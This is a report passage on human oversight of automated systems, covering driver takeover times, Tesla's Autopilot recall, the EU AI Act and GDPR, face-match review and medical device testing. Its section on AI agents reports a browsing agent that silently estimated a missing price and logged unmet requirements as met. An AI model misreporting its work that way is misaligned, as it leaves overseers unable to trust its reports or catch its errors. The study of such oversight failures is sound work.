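Driving researchers have measured how long people need to take over from automation. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 people in a simulator, asking them to take over when there was no emergency. The median was about 4.6 seconds after watching the road and 6.1 seconds after reading, and one driver took almost 26 seconds.

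The car then needs time to slow down. To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car travelling at speed *v* with braking rate *a* must start braking at least *v*/(2*a*) before it would have reached the obstacle at full speed. At 110 km/h with hard braking (8 metres per second squared), that is about 1.9 seconds.

| Driver | Takeover | Braking | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the pooled studies | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | 4.6 s |
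| Watching the road, no urgency | 4.6 s | 1.9 s | 6.5 s |
| Reading, no urgency | 6.1 s | 1.9 s | 8.0 s |
| Slowest in the simulator | 25.7 s | 1.9 s | 27.6 s |

NHTSA worked out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes in which an Autopilot car hit something ahead of it. It was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 of them, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42 and under two seconds in eight. If the obstacle was stationary, a driver who needed 4.6 seconds in total to stop could have done so in at least 59 of these crashes, but one who needed eight seconds could have been sure of stopping in only 19. These counts are optimistic because people in most takeover experiments get a signal to act, while the drivers in these crashes had to notice the hazard themselves.

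The same calculation applies to the hospital. Suppose a missed bleed needs treatment within 60 minutes. The scan waits up to 40 minutes to be read, reading takes three, calling the stroke team takes two and preparing treatment takes ten, which leaves five minutes in the worst case. If a junior radiologist then has to wait ten minutes for a senior colleague to approve the override, treatment comes too late, even though the staff followed the procedure and the controls worked as intended.

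A provider should do this calculation with slow responses as well as average ones. If the average response only just fits the time available, a large share of responses will be too slow.

### The warning sequence in UN Regulation 171

Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver looks away while the car is travelling faster than 10 km/h, each step must come no later than these times.

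| Time since looking away | What the car must do | Distance covered at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 153 m |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 244 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 397 m |
| 18 s | Begin the response to an unavailable driver, which ends in a safe stop | 550 m |

Warnings for taking hands off the wheel follow a slower sequence. The system prompts the driver to put their hands back on the wheel after five seconds, or after ten if it can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. It escalates the warning within another ten seconds and begins a safe stop at most ten seconds after that. If the car has begun this emergency response more than once, the manufacturer must prevent the driver from using the system again on that drive.

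These times are too long to protect a driver from a hazard that has just appeared. In 50 of the 109 Autopilot crashes, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds, so a driver who looked away as it appeared would have hit it before the first request was due. The sequence limits how long a driver can go without watching. Sudden hazards need another safeguard, and the regulation also requires automatic emergency braking.

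Eye tracking is limited because a driver can look at the road without taking in the traffic. Under the regulation, a driver can count as attentive again after as little as 200 milliseconds, so manufacturers are also required to deal with repeated short glances away.

The original version doesn't provide for hands-off driving, and the car may change lanes only if the driver commands or confirms it. Under newer rules, cars will be able to overtake without confirmation, either hands-off on motorways or hands-on on any road, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by ETSC, a European road safety group. A UN committee adopted the amendments in June 2026, as recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

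GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) shows that some governments had doubts. Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but feared that the other changes would bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. China asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the task force replied that new versions add uses rather than correct safety defects, which did not answer China's question. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement [2] to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would also let cars withhold hands-on requests on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. An amended version was due for a vote in November.

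### Tesla's driver monitoring

The United States doesn't apply Regulation 171, and its regulator, NHTSA, examined Autopilot after the cars were on the road. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside 377 where it couldn't determine what had happened, where another vehicle was at fault, or where Autopilot was not fully engaged or not relevant. In 211 of the rest, the car struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and those crashes killed 14 people.

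In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet these drivers had met Tesla's criteria for paying attention. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system in the 2020 Model 3 cars studied judged attention by measuring turning force on the steering wheel and did not use the camera that faces the driver. A hand resting on the wheel is weak evidence of where the driver is looking.

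The regulator called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use in many conditions. It also criticised the name "Autopilot", which may lead people to expect too much. The regulator could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve airbags. The case against Autopilot therefore depends on how the crashes happened, which is good evidence of a design fault but doesn't show how much risk Autopilot added per mile.

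Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 and changed the software remotely. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five changes:

- larger warning text, placed higher on the screen, in two models;
- stricter attention checks near traffic controls away from highways;
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera;
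- an optional setting in which overriding the steering also switches off the cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably.

The optional setting addresses the partial stop described above, but drivers of recalled cars had to find it in a menu and turn it on. They could also turn it off, even while driving. A provider that knows a mode confuses people should make the safer behaviour the default.

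### Did the recall work?

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (almost 99%) had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure the software's effect.

By May 2024, NHTSA had found 20 crashes in cars with the new software, including nine frontal collisions and five crashes that followed an unintended steering override. When its test centre obscured the cabin camera, it found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The crashes show that the update didn't remove the problem, but without the number of miles driven, it's unclear whether the update reduced it.

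The regulator asked Tesla for those figures, including weekly mileage with and without the remedy and the number of warnings. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published a conclusion.

The study by Mueller and colleagues suggests what to look for in such data. They followed 14 people new to assisted driving who used Autopilot for a month, with software from before the recall. The cars issued 3,858 attention reminders. Over the month, the drivers responded faster and fewer reminders escalated, but the drivers also looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities. They had learned how long they could wait before they had to respond, although prolonged inattention still led to 16 lockouts.

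Counting only escalated warnings would have suggested that the drivers were becoming more attentive. The sample was small and had no comparison group, but the same problem could arise with the CT software. If a prompt asks radiologists to look again, the hospital should measure whether they find more bleeds, because a quick response may only mean that they have learned to dismiss the prompt.

Concern has since shifted to Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system, which the recall query doesn't cover. In March 2026 the regulator moved its investigation of Full Self-Driving to the stage that typically precedes a recall and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). In September a member of Congress called for action on misuse of both systems (Claims Journal's *House Democrat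 Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026)), but neither event shows whether the Autopilot recall worked.

### Finding errors in an agent's work

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by using a browser or other software. Unlike a driver, who supervises one continuous activity, the agent's user may do something else for minutes or hours while it works. The user then returns to a long log and has to decide whether to accept the result.

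*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people oversee AI agents, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one, people asked a browsing agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common cause was that the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three people noticed.

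Another study compared ways of summarising an agent's finished task. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The designs were tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Still, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it read the wrong line there.

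For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the relevant screenshots and log entries. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with this design and 35 of 48 with the ordinary log. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both cases. They caught errors faster with the new design, in 230 seconds instead of 271, though this difference could be due to chance. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new design (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

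The researchers suspect the green check marks beside each requirement. A mark appeared whenever the agent's log recorded the requirement as met, even if it wasn't. A screen should show a check mark only when something other than the agent has verified the item, and label the rest "reported by the agent".

### When approval becomes routine

Many agents ask for permission as they go. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that frequent requests produce "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. To judge each request, users must remember the goal, follow the agent's plan and foresee what the action might cause. When nearly every request is harmless, they start to answer by habit and find it hard to switch back to careful thought when a harmful one appears. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn of a feedback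 loop in which training a system on users' responses may teach it that carelessly approved actions were good ones.

This is a position paper that draws on research into older automation and on users' own accounts. It doesn't measure how attention falls with each extra request, so a designer can't use it to work out how many requests are too many. But the mechanism is plausible and close to what happened with the attention reminders in cars.

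Suppose the hospital uses an agent to arrange follow-up scans for 20 patients a day. The agent takes 40 steps for each patient, three of which have lasting effects: cancelling an old appointment, booking a new one and sending a letter.

| | Approve every action | Approve consequential actions | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 800 | 60 | 20 finished cases |
| Suits | Short, unfamiliar tasks where any step could do harm | Actions that are hard to undo | Actions that staff can undo before they do harm |
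| Main weakness | Consent becomes a habit | An earlier mistake can make the action look right | The harm may come before the review |

With 800 requests a day, most of them to open a record or compare two dates, requiring approval for every action would probably give the least protection. Spain's AI agency generally recommends that approach for high-risk uses, but requiring approval only for consequential actions is better here, provided that fixed rules determine which actions count. If the agent decides, it may fail to ask about an action it has misjudged.

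The hospital can reduce the load further by combining the three requests for each patient into one. The request has to show the information the decision is based on. "Book a scan for Mr Smith on 4 May?" gives the clerk nothing to check. "No scan since March in this hospital's records. Other hospitals not searched" shows where the plan could be wrong. The clerk also needs more choices than yes and no. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to suggest an alternative, or to return to the step that had gone wrong and continue from there.

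Reviewing actions afterwards works for drafts and for letters that the system holds until the evening, but not for a cancelled appointment if another patient takes the slot within minutes. Delaying the effect of a consequential action can give staff time to reverse it, but it slows the service.

Stopping an agent needs as much care as stopping a pump or a car. If a clerk presses stop after the agent has cancelled a patient's old appointment but before it has booked the new one, the patient has no appointment. The agent should start nothing new, restore the old appointment if the slot is still free, and then halt. If it can't restore the appointment, the screen should show the patient's name and list what a person has to finish.

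## Choosing, training and empowering overseers

A stop control is useful only if the person using it can tell when to press it and doesn't need permission to do so. The provider designs the control, but Article 26(2), in the European Commission's text, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't define these four terms, so a hospital that uses the CT software has to turn them into job descriptions, rotas and management rules.

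### Four words on a night shift

The entries below are invented, and the last column gives a sign that would suggest each condition is missing.

| | Job description | Rota | Management rule | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Reads head CT scans accurately without software | One such reader on every shift | Nobody oversees the software before passing a reading test without it | A radiologist misses far more bleeds when the software is down |
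| Training | Knows which bleeds the software tends to miss | Paid hours before the first shift and after each major update | Staff who haven't trained on a new version don't oversee it | Staff learn of a documented limit from an accident |
| Authority | May override any result and stop the queue order | Names who can press stop on each shift | Managers don't punish an override made in good faith | Overrides happen mostly when a senior is in the room |
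| Support | Has set hours for oversight | A second reader on call | More than ten waiting scans trigger the call | Reading times shrink as the queue grows |

Competence is separate from training because a person can finish a course and still miss bleeds. The software misses ten bleeds each month, and the radiologist needs to be able to find these unaided. That skill can fade, and having radiologists record a finding before they see the software's output also keeps them in practice on every scan.

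Overseers can have more authority to report a problem than to dismiss an alert. The hospital could let a junior radiologist report a bleed on an unflagged scan alone, with immediate effect, but require a senior's agreement before the junior dismisses a flag. This would prevent a tired junior from dismissing a correct alert alone. The software raises 45 false alerts a month, so at three minutes each, a senior would spend at most two and a quarter hours a month agreeing that there was no bleed.

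The support overseers need is mostly time. One radiologist can read ten waiting scans within the 40-minute limit, but a few more would take too long. It is better to have a rule that a second reader joins when a fixed number of scans are waiting than to rely on the first reader to ask for help, because people under pressure may not notice how far behind they are or may not want to admit it.

### Keeping people interested

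Article 26(2) does not require overseers to be motivated. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites a stricter test by Sterz and colleagues, under which overseers are effective only if they have the means to intervene, know enough to see when to do so, are in control of their own actions (not exhausted, for example) and want to do the job properly. The article's four requirements cover the first three conditions reasonably well, but a deployer can meet those requirements with a bored overseer who has stopped caring.

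Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which 12 computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience oversaw an AI system that had marked student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They later called this inefficient, and several said they felt frustrated, bored or useless. One participant knew that the task was to oversee the AI but slipped back into old grading habits because the page looked like an ordinary exam.

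The participants then designed screens they would have preferred. Some groups left out the "accept" button for individual tests because it encouraged them to mark each one again. They grouped unusual answers, or gave priority to students who had narrowly failed. One participant looked for students whom the AI had failed unfairly, and found the work more satisfying than the others in the group did. Another felt bad about taking points away. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues.

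Faas and colleagues connect these wishes to SMART, a model from work psychology in which good work is stimulating, gives people mastery and autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. They derive 12 points from this for designers to consider and warn that the points can conflict. For example, two groups gave the AI a character, one of them a dancing penguin, which might make the work more pleasant but also lead people to trust the AI too much.

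The workshops recorded how people felt but didn't measure how many errors they caught. The advice to concentrate on borderline cases also suits grading better than radiology. Students just below the pass mark are easy to find, and marking everything again was a poor use of 20 minutes in the workshop. But a radiologist has to read every scan to find the ten missed bleeds among 865 unflagged scans, because nothing distinguishes them beforehand. The hospital's job description should therefore say "read each scan", because a radiologist told to "check the software" may reasonably start looking for shortcuts.

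Other parts of the model carry over more easily. Nobody should supervise the queue for a whole shift if they could alternate it with reading scans. Each month, the hospital could send radiologists the final diagnoses for scans on which they and the software disagreed. They would learn from seeing whether their overrides had helped anyone.

### Professionals who knew the tool was biased

Motivated overseers may still pursue the wrong goals. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

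The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that showed how much borrowed money they would pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system. The "fair" kind did not use gender or nationality, while the "generic" kind used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay increased with how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Of the professionals, 460 chose without AI, 474 saw the fair system's grades and 477 saw the generic system's. The researchers told the last group that its system took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

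- Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one.
- Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.
- With the generic system, the bias in favour of women became a bias against them, and Italians also lost out.
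- People's own preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. That fits how often they ignored the advice, but the advice still changed who got the job or the loan. A small influence in the same direction on every choice is enough to disadvantage a group, even though an auditor who looked at any single choice would see nothing wrong. The warning didn't prevent this, which is more evidence that the awareness required by Article 14(4)(b) is not enough.

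A company that pays recruiters only for the performance of the people they hire could make the problem worse by rewarding recruiters for following discriminatory advice. Most participants would have earned more by following whichever system they had. The generic systems predicted applicants' results with about 91% accuracy and the fair ones with 84.5%, though the researchers didn't test either kind on a separate set of people.

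The experiment did not vary company rules or culture, so it can't show how much organisational norms change decisions. The evidence on norms comes from interviews and workshops with 13 participants. They saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers is a small sample, but their accounts are believable, and they mean that written permission to override won't help much if staff think their manager wants the opposite.

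*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) recommends guidelines on when to override, a way for users to justify overrides, and monitoring of the final decisions for bias. A usable rule for recruiters might be to override the system when they have relevant information about the applicant that it lacks, and to write down what that information is. Participants believed they were better than AI at judging "soft" qualities, such as how an interview went. They may be right, but a vague impression from an interview can easily conceal prejudice, so the written reason should name something the applicant said or did.

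Training may slightly reduce people's tendency to follow biased AI recommendations. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington laboratory experiment in which people's hiring choices reflected the bias of the AI's recommendations. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations.

### When a human counts as involved

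Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as when the person explicitly consents. According to guidelines endorsed by the EU's data protection authorities in 2018, token human involvement doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

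The Court of Justice applied Article 22 to credit scores in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company that sells scores therefore can't escape Article 22 because a bank employee acts on the score later, if that employee nearly always follows it.

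The court didn't specify how much agreement with the score is too much. This is awkward when a system is accurate, because a sensible employee will seldom depart from its score. The employee can still show involvement by recording what other information they considered, and the bank can show that it gave them time to consider it.

Human involvement that satisfies the GDPR may not satisfy the AI Act, and vice versa. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person whose approval the process needs to a gate, and a person who can intervene in a process that otherwise runs by itself to a switch. Article 22 of the GDPR is widely read as requiring a gate, whereas the paper treats oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act as a switch, with a person prepared and able to intervene. Suppose software rejects job applicants automatically while a manager watches the totals and can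 halt it. The manager may be an effective overseer under Article 14, but ordinary rejections still happen without a human. If a clerk must instead approve every rejection, the process has a gate, but the clerk may never notice that the software rejects everyone over 50.

Regulators have started to describe what human intervention has to involve. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) draws partly on Article 14 of the AI Act. The final version, released that July, asks human assessors to consider all relevant factors, not only the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

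The authority's largest case on the subject was an easier one. In August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000 for Uber, whose software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. These counted as automated decisions because no human intervened at all, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). CNIL, the French authority, had passed on complaints from French drivers. The case concerned events between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has appealed, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Because no human was involved, the case gives little guidance to a company whose staff spend ten seconds on each decision.

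Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A similar test has applied in full to law enforcement since 5 February 2026, under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the UK's Data Protection Act. The consequences of failing the test have become milder. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the UK regulator, the ICO, as describing a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

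The ICO published draft guidance on these rules on 31 March 2026, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) sets out the scope. The guidance was probably still a draft in early December, since the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), from 13 November, lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* offers employers a practical interpretation, under which a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Even a careful appeals team wouldn't meet the first condition if it looked at a rejection three weeks later.

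### Officials who seldom depart from a score

Many public bodies formally allow staff to overrule a score, but some staff rarely do. Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into profiles that determined what help they could get. Counsellors could change a profile but rarely did. According to Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group that studied the scheme, and later accounts, this was because counsellors had little time, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed the software was objective. In the terms of Article 26(2), they lacked support, authority and training. Poland abolished the profiling after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme's legal basis.

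Prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and Spanish police have used VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner. Staff can override both systems, but journalists and outside auditors have reported that they seldom do. Spain has since introduced a second version of VioGén, so earlier counts of overrides don't describe what officers do now.

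Officials who rarely depart from a score may still be thinking for themselves, because an accurate score needs few corrections and they may agree with it. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research in which police officers followed AI advice selectively, depending on whether it matched their own professional judgement. But overriding a score is riskier for the official than accepting it. An officer who accepts a "low risk" score has followed procedure even if the woman is then attacked, whereas if the officer had personally lowered the score, the decision would have been theirs alone. A rule that protects good-faith overrides has to cover the ones that turn out badly, or staff will work out that agreeing is safer.

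Private employers may do no better. The ICO looked at how more than 30 of them used automated recruitment tools and found that employers often relied on them without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

### Can an oversight rule do harm?

The policy scholar Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which Green says nobody has properly examined. If that assumption is false, requiring oversight makes a flawed tool look acceptable without making it safer. An agency can then adopt the tool and avoid responsibility for the harm, since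 a person was supposed to catch the errors.

Wilson and colleagues call the general habit "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They point out that organisations have an incentive to do this under Article 22, because adding a person to a process can take it outside the rules on automated decisions. The *SCHUFA* judgment makes this harder for lenders and score providers, but someone still has to bring a case and show how the staff actually worked.

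In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident with an automated system, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. The name comes from the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

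The CT software could easily produce such a case. Twelve scans arrive within half an hour, the radiologist rushes and misses a bleed, and the patient dies. The log records that the radiologist opened the scan for 50 seconds and cleared it, but not that the hospital had scheduled one radiologist to do 36 minutes of work in 30, or that the software had put the scan at the back of the queue. The hospital should therefore investigate whether other competent radiologists, with the same scan, screen and workload, would have found the bleed. If most would have missed it, disciplining this radiologist will not protect future patients.

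Defenders of oversight reply that Green and Elish describe bad oversight. Under the definition Baum and Laux use, a person who lacks the information, authority or capacity to intervene effectively isn't providing human oversight, whatever their job title. An agency with a token overseer would then be breaking the law, and the remedy would be better staffing and stricter enforcement.

This reply works for the CT software. The hospital can give radiologists more time, have them read each scan before they see the software's output, and measure whether they find more bleeds. It works less well for the hiring tools in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Those overseers were professionals, could reject any recommendation, had no need to hurry and knew about the bias, but the outcomes still became discriminatory. Better conditions for the overseers would probably have helped less than removing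 gender and nationality from the model, though the nationality bias remained even after that change.

Another difficulty is that real oversight uses up some of the staff time that many organisations buy these systems to save. A job centre that gives counsellors 20 minutes to question each profile may no longer save any time.

Green would instead require agencies to justify a tool before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review that justification. Requiring this evidence first is better because, under Article 26(2), a deployer can assign an overseer, start using the system and find out months later that the overseer catches almost none of its errors. By then the organisation may have cut the staff who used to do the work.

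### Two people for every face match

Under Article 14(5), two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm each match from a remote biometric identification system, such as a station camera that looks for wanted people. According to the Act's recitals, one of the two may be the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the system to log both checks automatically.

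Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are unrelated, both will confirm 20% × 20%, or 4%. As with the radiologist and the CT software, though, the errors are probably related, because some false matches are harder to spot than others. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 false matches show people who look very alike, and each reviewer confirms 80% of these lookalikes and 5% of the rest, which is still 20% overall. Working separately, both will confirm 128 lookalikes and two of the others. If the second reviewer can see that the first has confirmed a match, and drops half of their own objections as a result, both will confirm another 35.

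| How the review works | False matches confirmed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 200 |
| Two, separately, errors unrelated | 40 |
| Two, separately, fooled by the same lookalikes | 130 |
| Two, and the second sees the first's decision | 165 |

The third row is probably closer to real use than the second, because a face recognition system searches a database for the most similar faces, so its mistakes are likely to be lookalikes. A bigger database will contain more people who happen to resemble the person in the picture.

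Research on human face matching gives little reason for confidence. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White and colleagues (2015) asked people to find a target among the candidates that such software had returned. Participants made many mistakes, and passport staff who used this kind of software at work did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did clearly better, which suggests that the requirement for competence in Article 14(5) matters at least as much as the requirement for two people. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, Howard and colleagues (2020) also found that telling people an algorithm's decision about a pair of faces shifted their own judgement towards it.

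The deployer should therefore hide the first reviewer's decision until the second has recorded their own. Both reviewers will still know the algorithm's decision, because they see only pairs of faces that it matched. Mixing in pairs that it rejected would make its decision less obvious, but would create extra work.

Police forces may have only one reviewer where the law's exception to the two-person rule applies. When police search recorded footage, the European Commission's text of Article 26(10) still provides some protection. Police may not rely solely on the system's output for a decision that harms someone legally. They must also document each use in the police file and report on their use every year. For a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, they need authorisation within 48 hours, except when they are first trying to identify a potential suspect. The authorisation must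 come from a judicial authority or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to court review.

Adding a second reviewer also means that more true matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of true matches and their errors are unrelated, 19% of true matches will fail to get two confirmations. A police force might respond by sending disagreements to a third person. This would reduce the loss to 2.8% but raise the share of false matches with two confirmations from 4% to 10.4%, even with unrelated errors. Article 14(5) requires two confirmations but doesn't say what should happen after a rejection, so a force could keep asking until two people confirm the match. The deployer needs to decide in advance how to handle rejections, and a rejection by one competent reviewer should probably be enough to stop an arrest.

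## Testing oversight before release

Staffing rules, screens and stop controls protect people only if overseers catch the system's errors, and a provider can test whether they do before it sells the system. The provider of the CT software can start with the user tests that medical device makers already run. Engineers developed those tests mainly to find confusing controls and displays, so the provider has to add to them to learn whether radiologists notice a bleed that the software missed.

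### The procedure for medical devices

IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices, sets out a process that starts with describing the users and ends with a final test. The FDA's 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, recommends much the same steps and goes into more detail on testing. It calls the final test "human factors validation", while the standard calls it "summative evaluation".

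| Step | What the provider does | Example for the CT software |
|---|---|---|
| Define users and settings | Describes who will use the device, where, and with what training | Junior and senior radiologists in a dim reading room, with phone calls |
| Find use-related hazards | Lists each task, the mistakes people could make and the harm that could follow | Skimming an unflagged scan; dismissing a correct flag |
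| Formative evaluation | Tries mock-ups and prototypes on users, fixes problems and repeats | Two of five radiologists read "no flag" as "no bleed", so the wording changes |
| Summative evaluation | Tests the final design on intended users, covering every task where a mistake could cause serious harm | Hospital radiologists read scans, override results and stop the queue order |

In formative rounds, participants may think aloud and the company's own staff may take part, although the FDA warns that people who know the device can give misleading results. In the stricter summative test, participants don't think aloud, because people don't normally do that, and nobody tells them to read the manual. They get the same training as real users, then wait an hour or even days before the test, since people forget some of what they learn. Observers record mistakes and "close calls", in which someone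 makes a dangerous mistake but recovers in time, and then interview participants about each one.

If the test exposes a serious problem, the FDA expects the provider to show with test data that its fix works, even if the fix is clearer instructions or extra training.

A company can follow the whole usability process and still make a device that people use badly. In a webinar on the usability standard that the FDA recognises, agency staff explained that conformity shows a valid process but isn't a pass or fail result, so reviewers may ask for the data behind it.

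### Where the American and European rules stand

The 2016 guidance still applies. In May 2026 the FDA added a second document, effective 1 August, on how much human factors information companies should include in an application to sell a device. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, describes three categories. Category 1 calls for a short summary, Category 2 for a rationale for leaving out test data, and Category 3 for a full report with a summative test.

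The FDA's final guidance, unlike the 2022 draft, lets a company whose device involves critical tasks argue that it needn't submit test data, for example because similar interfaces have a record of safe use (Lenz, 2026, *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*). Lenz expects FDA reviewers to keep asking for the data anyway.

One of the FDA's examples of Category 1 is software that detects lesions in the gut. The company improves the detection algorithm but doesn't change the user interface, so it only needs to submit a summary. That makes sense for buttons and menus, but a better algorithm can change the overseer's task. For example, more sensitive CT software would miss even fewer bleeds, and radiologists might find a smaller share of those it still misses. FDA staff stressed at the briefing that the categories determine what a company submits and don't change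 how it should test. The CT provider could therefore submit only a summary and still repeat its reading test.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software is closer to what testing oversight requires because it addresses how well the "human-AI team" performs. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it as a lower priority. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, but it still appears to be a draft as of early December 2026. For generative AI there is only a discussion paper, which FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper explores a competency-based approach, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Testing only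 the device's competence wouldn't show whether a doctor notices its mistakes.

In Europe, the CT software will have to meet both the Medical Devices Regulation and the AI Act. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board have issued guidance on how the two laws fit together (MDCG, 2025). The provider will still go through one integrated assessment after the Digital Omnibus, according to Team-NB, which represents the bodies that carry out these assessments. Team-NB warns that its members may first need a new designation under the AI Act.

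Industry has criticised the overlap as duplication (Petrie-Flom Center, *AI in Medicine*, 2026). In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving the device rules to Section B of the Act's Annex I, so that most of the Act would no longer apply to devices directly. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) calls this change central to the Commission's reforms. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices where they were, which disappointed the industry group MedTech Europe (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expects lawmakers to settle the matter mainly in the coming revision of the device rules. Meanwhile, the provider can plan one user test that serves both laws, because under device law the provider is already expected to control the risk of mistakes in use.

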